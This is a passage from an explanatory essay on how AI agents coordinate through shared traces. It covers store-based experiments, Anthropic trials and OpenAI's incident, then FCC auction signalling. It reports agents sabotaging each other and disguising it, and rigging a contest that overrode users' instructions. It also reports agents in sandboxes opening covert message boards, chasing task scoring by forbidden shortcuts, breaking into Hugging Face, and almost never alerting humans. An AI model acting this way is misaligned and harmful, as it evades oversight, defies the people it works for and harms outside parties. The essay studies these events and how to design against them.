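| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
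| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

More capable models were not consistently more likely to coordinate. GPT-5 nano agents, which ran on the smallest OpenAI model tested, read what other agents had written in nearly every run, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so in every run, but agents using the larger Claude Sonnet 5 did so in very few.

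A cross-agent read did not guarantee success. GPT-5 nano's agents made cross-agent reads in 45 runs, but both partners got the answer right in only 15 of them. An agent may read an irrelevant entry, as X did, or only one partner may find what it needs. But none of the main study's 1,214 valid runs without a cross-agent read, across both labs, ended in joint success.

Most of the difference between models came from whether their agents wrote anything to the store. At least one agent listed the store's contents in 533 of the original lab's 534 runs. Across both labs, there were 501 runs in which an agent's listing included an entry written by another agent, and in 493 of them an agent then read another agent's entry. In the original lab's 100 runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, agents had no partner's result to read because none of them saved one.

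### Someone writes, and someone looks afterwards

In early November, both labs ran further tests under a plan they had fixed in advance. In one test, they removed only the prompt's words about checking the workspace again. In both labs, GPT-6 Astra's runs with a cross-agent read fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Joint success fell from 49 runs to 1 in the original lab and from 47 to 0 in the replication.

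All the partners looked in the store at their first step, before anyone had written to it. The other partner's first entry typically appeared one step later, so an agent had to look again to find it. The table shows what happened to the 100 partners in the original lab's 50 runs.

| What happened | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent listed the store after the other partner wrote | 99 | 0 |
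| The other partner never wrote | 1 | 71 |
| The agent submitted before the other partner wrote | 0 | 16 |
| The agent was still working when the other partner wrote, but never listed the store again | 0 | 13 |

The instruction therefore made GPT-6 Astra's agents look again and made them more likely to write, perhaps because an agent that expects to return to the store has more reason to leave something in it. For GPT-5.4 mini in the original lab, the instruction mainly affected looking. Without it, runs with a cross-agent read dropped from 33 to 11, but a partner wrote about as often. Claude Sonnet 5's agents rarely wrote with or without the instruction.

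When the prompt included the instruction, GPT-6 Astra agents read what other agents had written in 100% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 4%. Without it, the rate was 2% for both models. A tester who used only the shorter prompt might have concluded that neither model coordinates through a shared store.

In another test, the researchers put both halves of the calculation into the store before the agents started. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had not coordinated in any of its 100 earlier runs, reached joint success in all 50 runs in each lab. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48 of 50 runs in one lab and all 50 in the other. The agents typically listed the store's contents at their first step and read the missing value at their second. Both models were therefore already able to use another agent's result.

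The test doesn't prove that failing to write was these models' only problem, since an agent that finds the value at once doesn't have to wait or look again. But it shows that an operator can't rely on a model that leaves no traces of its own as a safeguard. Such a model may still use traces left by others, although Abrahamsson and colleagues did not test groups of different models. Deleting the instruction would also be a fragile safeguard, because "check your work" is ordinary advice that anyone might add to a prompt.

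### Separate stores

Both labs also gave each agent its own store, without changing the prompts or operations. GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to none in the original lab and from 47 of 50 to none in the replication. Neither partner could calculate the other's half, so without a shared store they could have succeeded only by a lucky guess or through some unknown route between them. The test confirms that no such route existed and that all the coordination had depended on the shared store.

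The agents behaved much the same whether their stores were shared or separate. A partner wrote to a store in all 50 runs either way. The partners used separate stores more, averaging 6.2 times each compared with 5.0 in the original lab, because they kept looking for a value that never arrived. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating stores unless sharing is intended, and recording who wrote each entry in shared ones.

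They also see the equal rates of writing as a sign that agents were keeping notes for themselves. In the terms used for animals, the entries would be cues, not signals. But the agents could not tell which kind of store they had, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have written in either kind. To distinguish the two motives, researchers would have to tell some agents that nobody else can see the store and others that somebody can.

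The agents' recorded reasoning is stronger evidence. In the original lab's main study, 381 partners made a cross-agent read, and only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process. Twenty of those 21 did so before they had seen anyone else's entry, so they were guessing from the wording of the task. None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 partners mentioned anyone else. They seem to have treated C_A and C_B as values to look up, though a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it.

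### A note from a stranger

Agents behave differently once they have evidence that someone may read what they write. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of a model to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only a limited number of inputs for each function, so agents with functions in common could do better by pooling their results. In one part of the study, the agents had no messaging tool, and their prompts mentioned neither other agents nor the shared folder they could all write to. The folder contained a note from a fictitious "Agent 006" proposing that they exchange data through files.

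Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in every run where they could test four or eight inputs per function. They wrote more when they had functions in common, and less when they could test 32 inputs and needed less help. Agents running GPT-6 Luna never wrote anything, although 149 of the 150 saw the note. Some agents running Claude Fable 5.1 decided that the request was irrelevant to their work or might not be trustworthy.

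These messages were signals, since the agents wrote them for others to read. But the note had already told the agents that another agent was there and what it wanted. When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to make contact. In the Tampere experiment, agents did write to an empty store, but the prompt had offered it to them for their own notes. The two experiments suggest that agents readily continue an exchange someone else has started, and that ordinary note-taking can start one by accident.

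### How far the Tampere results hold

The second researcher first tried the experiment with new prompts, before repeating it with the original ones. The new prompts also asked agents to look at the workspace again, but told each partner that the other value was not given. Cross-agent reads were less common than with the original prompts. They occurred in 41 of 50 runs for GPT-6 Astra, 2 of 33 for GPT-5.4 and none of 50 for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-6 Astra reached joint success in only 13 runs. The wording may not fully explain the difference, because the second researcher had also run the four OpenAI models at lower reasoning effort settings.

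GPT-5 nano's results under the new wording show that counting cross-agent reads can be misleading. These reads occurred in 17 of 50 runs, but the agents never listed the store or reached joint success. Many had saved their work under names such as "calc" and "temp", and when they read it back, they got whatever another agent had since saved under the same name. Counting only reads of names that the reader had not used itself reduced the 17 runs to 2. This stricter rule did not change the count in the original lab, where every run with a cross-agent read had at least one that met the rule.

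Lost runs are a more serious problem for some models. In the replication with the original prompts, GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 runs because its agents put several commands into one reply, which the program rejected. GPT-5.4 mini often did the same, and in the November tests the losses probably biased its results. With shared stores and the full prompt, the original lab found cross-agent reads in 33 of 50 runs, but the replication found them in 6 of the 29 that survived. About half of the rejected replies began with a write command, so the program was removing agents that were about to leave something a partner could read.

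The cause seems to be the intermediary service through which the replication reached the model. The researchers later sent the same 50 requests both directly to OpenAI and through the service. None of the direct replies contained several commands, but seven or eight of the replies through the service did. The results for GPT-6 Astra don't have this problem, since it lost no runs in either lab.

The original lab also produced most of its main data after its researcher had seen early figures from the trial with new prompts. For the November tests, both labs recorded digital fingerprints of their plans before starting and of their results before exchanging them. The findings about separate stores and the instruction to look again are therefore the study's most reliable.

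These findings are limited to small calculations. The task named both halves of the calculation, and 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original lab's main study were of entries with such names. On a software project, an agent would often have to work out which of many files contains what it needs, without knowing what another agent would have named that file. All the agents in a run were also copies of one model, so they were more likely to save and look for things in the same way.

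Agents doing ordinary programming work appear to search for each other's results much less often. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports, as a side finding, that some agents tried to get information from parallel runs. In 72 of about 43,000 runs, an agent searched a database of earlier sessions for similar ones. Other agents looked for other runs' solution files, which they did not have permission to open, although all the agents could use the same temporary folder. These agents could do their tasks alone, whereas the Tampere partners needed each other to finish.

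### Three agents and one program

The Tampere partners wanted the same answer, but in August 2026 Anthropic studied a harder case by giving three copies of a Claude model contradictory instructions. Each had to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different programming language. The agents worked on separate machines but changed the same server, and at first none knew about the others. They discovered one another when their changes interfered with each other.

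A replaced program is a work trace from which an agent can tell that somebody wanted something different, but not why. With every model Anthropic tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', in some cases disguising what they had done. A few considered the correct explanation, that the others were colleagues who had been given different orders.

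Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model and sorted the trials by how the conflict ended. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out of the server. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, all three agents agreed to stand down or to settle the conflict another way.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials (about 118) ended in a truce. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. In most trials with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, the agents reached a settlement within two hours.

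In many of the successful trials, the agents made truces by leaving each other notes, because they had no messaging tool. They wrote in text files beside the code and in commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to saved changes. They apologised for the sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. They also removed the harmful programs they had installed. Both kinds of text are marker traces, and here they worked as messages. Repeating the experiment with agents that could change the code but not leave notes would show how much the truces depended on language.

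The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look good partly because it describes only how the trials ended. In some trials, one agent had first taken control by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out the other agents before looking for a better solution. More skilled agents could take drastic action sooner, whether or not they later cooperated.

Agents sometimes agreed to a truce that their users had not asked for. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language made the application run fastest. The agent responsible for the Rust version considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the others gave up the code and abandoned their users' instructions, though none of those users had agreed to the contest. If the agents had asked for a human decision, the three users could have chosen for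 themselves.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that over-eager agents can turn a small mistake in their instructions into a serious conflict. He adds that training offers no simple remedy, because an agent that readily defers to others may join them in something harmful, while one that never gives up its own task may fight them over it.

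Agents can also misread each other's work without being hostile. Mediratta and colleagues gave pairs of agents conflicting programming tasks and had some pairs take turns on the same code. When the second agent could see the history of the first one's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when it saw only the current code. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the earlier changes as a normal part of the program and built on them. With it, they often compared the edits with their own task and replaced them as failed attempts at it, because the history didn't show what the first agent had been trying to do.

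Such conflicts may persist even when agents can message each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with groups in which each user had their own agent. The groups shared resources such as a codebase or the money for a food order, and did worse than the single agent in all four settings. The remedy depended on the setting. A leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with food orders.

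### A queue with no turns

Looking again helped the Tampere partners, but it can do harm when each look uses up a resource the agents share. The Anthropic agents that flooded a job system had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs to keep sending requests for them. A single program making 30 attempts a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, and in one run the system received more than 20,000 requests for every job it accepted.

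Trying often makes sense for one agent because it raises the chance of being there when a place becomes free. If all the agents do it, none gains an advantage and the system uses its capacity to turn them away. The queue also gave the agents little to coordinate with, since they could learn that a request had failed but not who was waiting, how long they had waited or whose turn should come next. A shared list of waiting jobs would have provided this information, as the claim files did for Carlini's agents.

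Anthropic attributes the flood partly to how alike the agents were. People facing a full queue might wait, complain or do something else, and those differences would spread out the demand. Computer networks deal with a similar problem by making each machine wait a random interval before it tries again, which separates machines that would otherwise keep colliding.

Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody betrays than if everyone does. Although the agents could communicate, they all switched to betrayal at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

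## Two cases in which AI agents found each other's traces

In the Tampere experiment, researchers supplied the store and told the agents to use it for their notes. In two cases in 2026, agents found each other's traces in places nobody had intended for sharing. Anthropic's agents found old searches on shopping websites, and there is no evidence that they did more than recognise them. OpenAI's agents noticed each other in a service for installing software and turned it into a message board. Hundreds of them then used it to attack another company.

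### Searches that became web pages

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had left traces on the web while being tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. An agent tries many searches for each question, and some of them reach shopping sites. Some of these sites automatically create a permanent page for whatever a visitor looks up, with the words of the query in the page's address. Search engines can list these pages, so a later agent with the same question may find an earlier agent's query among its results.

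One agent recognised that "AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle" and concluded that the pages didn't contain what it was looking for.

The pages are cues, since they are by-products of searching. They accumulate because every run of the test can add more and the sites keep them. They may remain for years, whereas an ant trail evaporates once ants no longer need it. Besides showing that an agent was there, a query may show how it split up the several clues in a BrowseComp question or which answer it suspected.

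Such pages could become focal points. There are only so many sensible ways to break up a question, so agents working on it will tend to phrase their searches alike. Their pages would cluster around a few phrasings that later agents are also likely to search. An agent that found several of these pages might take the phrasing as promising, continue from it and add another page to the cluster. It might instead avoid those searches, as ants avoid a branch marked "no entry", or conclude that it was taking a test.

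However, Anthropic's report doesn't show that the pages changed what any later agent did. It isn't obvious how an agent would benefit from knowing that others had asked the same question if the page holds no answer. In Paredes García's model of a shared medium, an agent can observe a trace without acting on it, because whether an observation prompts action is a separate condition. The agent that identified the pages did observe a trace, but this was stigmergy only if the trace also affected what the agent did next.

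Copies of one model would probably phrase their searches alike anyway, so a test would have to compare agents whose search results include the old pages with agents whose results don't.

Any effect of these traces on test scores was probably small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in the multi-agent version of the BrowseComp test, improved checks found 11 answers that agents had obtained in unintended ways and that earlier checks had missed. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A page that contains only an old query should help an agent less than a leaked answer would.

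### How OpenAI's agents noticed each other

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can affect. It intended most of the agents to work alone and gave many of them no internet access. They still needed packages, ready-made pieces of software that other programs rely on, so OpenAI let them install packages from Artifactory, a service it ran internally. Many agents shared a login, and the service did not hide one user's activity from another.

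According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note or file in some outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents noticed it, realised that they could use the system to collaborate, and began to exchange information on purpose.

The earliest events in OpenAI's technical report follow this sequence only loosely. On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. While trying to get around the restriction, it happened to write a file to the package service. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it. It didn't expect much, adding "but likely no" when it considered the idea. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and over time they wrote more of their own.

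The file of May 8 was an accident, and the note of May 12 was already a request to whoever might read it, so OpenAI's account of these days includes no agent that kept notes for itself and was then discovered. The agents could start the board without breaking into anything because their shared login let them write to the service.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduces parts of the incident, divides it into four steps: an agent writes something it shouldn't to a shared system, another notices the files, an agent answers the requests it finds there, and another uses the answer. The study argues that safety tests usually look for one kind of misbehaviour in one agent's run, but in the incident several kinds built on each other over many thousands of runs. Some of these acts were not serious by themselves.

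### A board erased and rebuilt

By July 4, the agents were using the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down.

OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks later, is less flattering. One of its teams had seen message-board activity in late May, and on June 27 staff traced suspicious network activity to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board, but decided the test could continue. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so they erased it only as a side effect of the repair.

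OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging notes again through another feature of the same service. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about those notes started a second board, which soon became the main one.

That agent called itself PHASEONE10841. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. While exploring the package service, the agent found that it could add entries. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the service, because their requests for packages left visible traces. It then added an entry to ask for ideas.

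The request was so terse that an outsider would have struggled to understand it. Other agents answered quickly, perhaps because they ran the same or similar models and were working on similar tasks. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 apparently believed the agents had all thought of messaging independently.

Erasing the first board removed the traces, but the agents still tended to create them. The model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned the habit then. Ants can similarly return to a poor food source from memory after its pheromone has gone. Eichhorn and colleagues cite a September 4 report of another message board used by OpenAI's agents.

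### What the investigators could count

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

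| Kind of entry, July 7–13 | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

To check whether their records were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and found the agents behind 99 of them. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, covered only about 30%.

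They had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates, agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves, and their remit did not cover its training or the boards of May. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents wanted or how well they worked together.

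### Jobs, rules and quarrels

Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't solve as intended, and they used the board to look for some other way to get credit. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but could use much more computing before it had to stop. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings, and the new agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

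The investigators' figures suggest that the agents were organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The newcomer sent only about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

The attack also grew largely without orders. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. On July 11, agents got into parts of the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90% joined in, though some may have helped only briefly.

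The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason. Most of the others seem to have read what other agents had achieved and chosen their own part of the work. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents also developed rules, some of which spread by imitation. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because it found the main list too crowded. A partner used this mailbox and later made its own. When another agent set up a mailbox, an agent inspected it and copied the design within seven minutes. The copy eventually held 124 entries.

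Other rules controlled who could change something. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the one agent responsible for it didn't respond. A teammate looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when an agent invited vetoes of a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

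Agents also interfered with each other. One group's programs kept blocking another group's queue despite requests to pause. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something. Agents then began digitally signing important messages so that others could check the sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one recipient seems to have obeyed a signed order without checking it.

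Some agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one as saying, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a veto. But such objections rarely made much difference. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another had doubts until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

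### Where stigmergy ended

The agents were forbidden to communicate, but much of what they did on the board was ordinary messaging. The table separates the ways one agent's activity reached another.

| What an agent found | Intended reader | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of another agent's package requests | None | Cue |
| A stray file or test entry | None | Cue |
| A request for help from anyone | Any agent | Marker trace used as a signal |
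| A mailbox design worth copying | Its owner's contacts | Cue to the agent that copied it |
| A reply to a named agent, or an order with a deadline | One agent or a few | Message |

The first reply is the best point at which to say that stigmergy ended and messaging began. Until then, an agent could only respond to what it happened to find. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes coordination that remained stigmergic, since its agents used each other's results and hardly ever mentioned one another. At OpenAI, the stage before the first reply was short. PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours exploring the service before it asked for help, and within a few more hours dozens of agents were answering questions and giving themselves names.

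Names matter here because an agent needs to know which agent it is dealing with when it gives orders, makes a promise or accuses another of ignoring a request, whereas a termite can build on any termite's pellet. This reliance on names made impersonation a problem. The investigators counted more than a third of the messages as replies that named a sender or recipient, and they think the true share is higher.

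Messages also let agents bargain and put pressure on each other, which they could hardly have done by looking at each other's package requests. Two agents agreed to run the same protective program for each other. Some agents recruited volunteers, from among those with little budget left, for experiments likely to ruin the volunteers' chances of success. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment after agreeing to it. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the volunteer seems to have given in.

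But stigmergy continued alongside the messages. The board kept everything, so an agent that arrived on July 11 could read an exchange from July 9 between agents that had since stopped. Agents also drew conclusions from silence. When one volunteer announced a dangerous test and then failed to report back, others concluded within about ten minutes that it had crashed for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Paredes García's model allows direct messages in a system that also coordinates through its medium.

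The package service showed the agents that others were present and gave them a place to write, but it didn't by itself give them hierarchies and deadlines. The agents already shared a language, so they didn't have to invent a code, whereas the players of Cat & Dog did.

### Why it happened

OpenAI partly blames impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But agents with unsolvable tasks would also tend to run longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. It is hard to tell how much of their board use was due to the difficulty of the task and how much to having more time to look around.

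Another proposed cause is multi-agent training. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. OpenAI reviewed one training run of the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI describes no comparison with a model that had never used the tool, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether multi-agent training was a cause.

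An experiment with another company's model suggests that OpenAI's training isn't necessary for agents to start using a board. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes runs with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers on an offline network. Listing a shared message board in one line of their configuration, with no rule against using it, was enough for agents to start coordinating there. In the control condition, the board was still running, but that line listed a read-only copy of a software source instead. The experiment doesn't reproduce the discovery at OpenAI, where the agents had to realise that a package service could serve as a board. Coordination was also limited, since none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no key passed from one agent to another.

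OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that the instructions and software used with its public models can make them over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym. That test didn't measure how many agents would still have joined a board. OpenAI also has programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

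*Deviant Machines* (2026) points out a disagreement about why the agents chose Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In their sample of 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so both explanations are probably right about many of the agents.

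OpenAI adds that the agents had nothing to gain. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, though they had obtained it by a forbidden shortcut. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring would also check their method, and they repeated this on the board. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check the method. The mistake resembled an outdated "no entry" mark, because agents that believed it held back answers that would have passed. An agent that submitted its answer anyway could not have corrected the board, since its run ended when it submitted.

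## What happens when the shared medium is redesigned

An operator often can't remove a shared medium, because the agents need the repository, the package service or the price list to do their work. But that work rarely requires every property of the medium. For example, agents could have installed software through OpenAI's package service without seeing one another's requests. The table lists six properties of a medium and the expected effect of changing each.

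| Property | Possible change | Harder afterwards | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Only the operator adds entries | Leaving traces on purpose | Reading what the operator supplies |
| Who can read | Each agent sees only its own entries | Any coordination through this medium | Coordination through another medium |
| Whether entries name their authors | Hide the names | Promises, threats and orders | Continuing a stranger's work |
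| How fine the values are | Offer a short list of options | Codes | Actions with an obvious meaning, such as claiming a task |
| How soon entries appear | Show them a day later | Quick replies | Slow exchanges between agents that keep running |
| How long entries last | Delete them after a day | Passing results to later agents | Exchanges between agents that work at the same time |

The effects of delay and deletion depend on how long the agents last. An agent that runs for six hours never gets an answer through a board that updates once a day, but a company can wait months for one.

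These predictions are based on how traces work. In three markets, a public authority changed what competitors could write or see, and economists studied the results.

### Bids with a market number in them

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies. Companies can bid on many licences at once, and the auction ends when a round brings no new bids. In the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. Bidders could enter any whole number of dollars above a minimum. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

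Two companies, USWest and McLeod, wanted the same licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). Cramton and Schwartz (1999) reconstruct the contest from the published bids in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*.

| Round | What the companies bid |
|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod bids $795,000 for Rochester |
| 59 | USWest bids $875,000 for Rochester and $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had the highest bid |
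| 60 | McLeod bids $345,000 to retake the lead in Waterloo, $58,000 more than its earlier bid |
| 62 | McLeod bids $963,000 for Rochester |
| 64 | USWest bids $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod also had the highest bid |
| 65 | McLeod bids $69,000 to retake the lead in Marshalltown and makes no further bid for Rochester |

USWest punished McLeod by bidding against it in Iowa, and used the last three digits of those bids to identify the market it wanted McLeod to leave. Three digits can take 1,000 values, which is about 10 bits of information, and choosing them added less than $1,000 to a bid.

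Companies could also do this without the digits. When NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid for a licence in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that NextWave had led for more than 100 rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg and left Canton to NorthCoast. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of retaliation among 23,157 bids. The retaliating company won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with market numbers and 7 of the 14 without them, about half the time either way. The comparison is rough because they left out ambiguous cases, including some in which a single bid without a number worked immediately.

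Six of the 153 bidders retaliated more than once. They won 476 licences, about 40% of what was on offer when measured by population covered. For two of the three types of licence, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of this gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz still found a gap of about $1.36. The FCC reserved the third type for smaller companies, and competition for it was stiffer. There the two groups paid almost the same on average, though the six paid about 24 cents less after adjustment.

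The researchers estimate that the government lost only $12 million to $18 million, out of more than $2 billion, on the licences that companies won directly by retaliating. They suspect that the threat of retaliation lowered prices much more widely, which would explain why the six companies paid less overall. But companies that are good at buying cheaply may also be more likely to retaliate. The evidence for the signalling itself is stronger, although Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the matter, describe it as circumstantial.

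### A short menu, then no names

The FCC first replaced typed bids in its auctions with a menu of fixed amounts, usually nine. If the minimum bid was $300,000, the next option might be $330,000, so a bidder would have to bid $30,000 more to send a different signal. A choice among nine amounts carries at most 3.2 bits of information. In 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction was over.

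The menu made it impossible to write a market number into a bid, but a company could still choose which licence to bid on. With 1,479 licences, that choice can carry more than 10 bits of information. A 2006 auction used the menu but still showed bidders' names. In it, Cavalier Wireless bid for a licence in Hawaii that T-Mobile had led for about 60 rounds. In the next round, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile made no other bid during the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

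Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four large auctions. They counted bids more than 5% above the minimum, which a company might use to intimidate others. For the last two auctions, they also counted episodes that looked like retaliation. The table gives the count under their strictest definition.

| Auction | Amounts a bidder could choose | Names | Bids well above the minimum | Apparent retaliation |
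|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Any | Shown | 4.3% | – |
| 2000–01 | Menu of nine | Shown | 1.0% | – |
| 2006 | Menu of nine | Shown | 1.1% | 38 episodes |
| 2008 | Menu of one to three | Hidden | 0.03% | 17 episodes |

High bids became rarer after the menu was introduced, even though companies could still make them. The further drop in 2008 is weaker evidence, because the menu was shorter by then. Retaliation fell by more than half when the FCC hid bidders' names, although companies placed over twice as many bids in 2008 as in 2006. But under the researchers' loosest definition of retaliation, it fell only from 317 episodes to 275.

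Some of the 17 remaining episodes may be coincidences, since a company that can't see who outbid it has trouble choosing whom to punish. In others, companies may have guessed correctly who outbid them. While the 2008 auction was still running, RCR Wireless (2008) reported that observers were confident they could tell Google's bids from Verizon's.

Both changes seem to have worked in the expected direction. But the auctions also differed in their licences, their opening prices and the size of the bidding companies, and Bajari and Yeo accept that bidders may have found subtler ways to collude. The evidence for hiding names comes mainly from comparing two auctions.

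It probably helped that bidders lost the ability to type any number before their names were hidden. Hiding names first would have achieved little, because bidders can identify themselves through the amounts they enter if those amounts are fine-grained enough. NorthCoast, for example, ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature.

MetroPCS, a smaller phone company, was also among those who opposed anonymity. It argued that lenders are reassured by seeing which other companies want a licence, so hiding names would make it harder for small bidders to borrow. As a compromise, the FCC had planned in 2006 to hide names unless the bidders could together buy at least three times what was on sale. The ratio came to 3.04, so the FCC left the names visible.

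### Fares that nobody could buy yet

US airlines sent their fares to a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned jointly. Travel agents needed the database to sell tickets, and every airline could read the others' entries. An entry could include coded notes and the first and last dates the fare was on sale.

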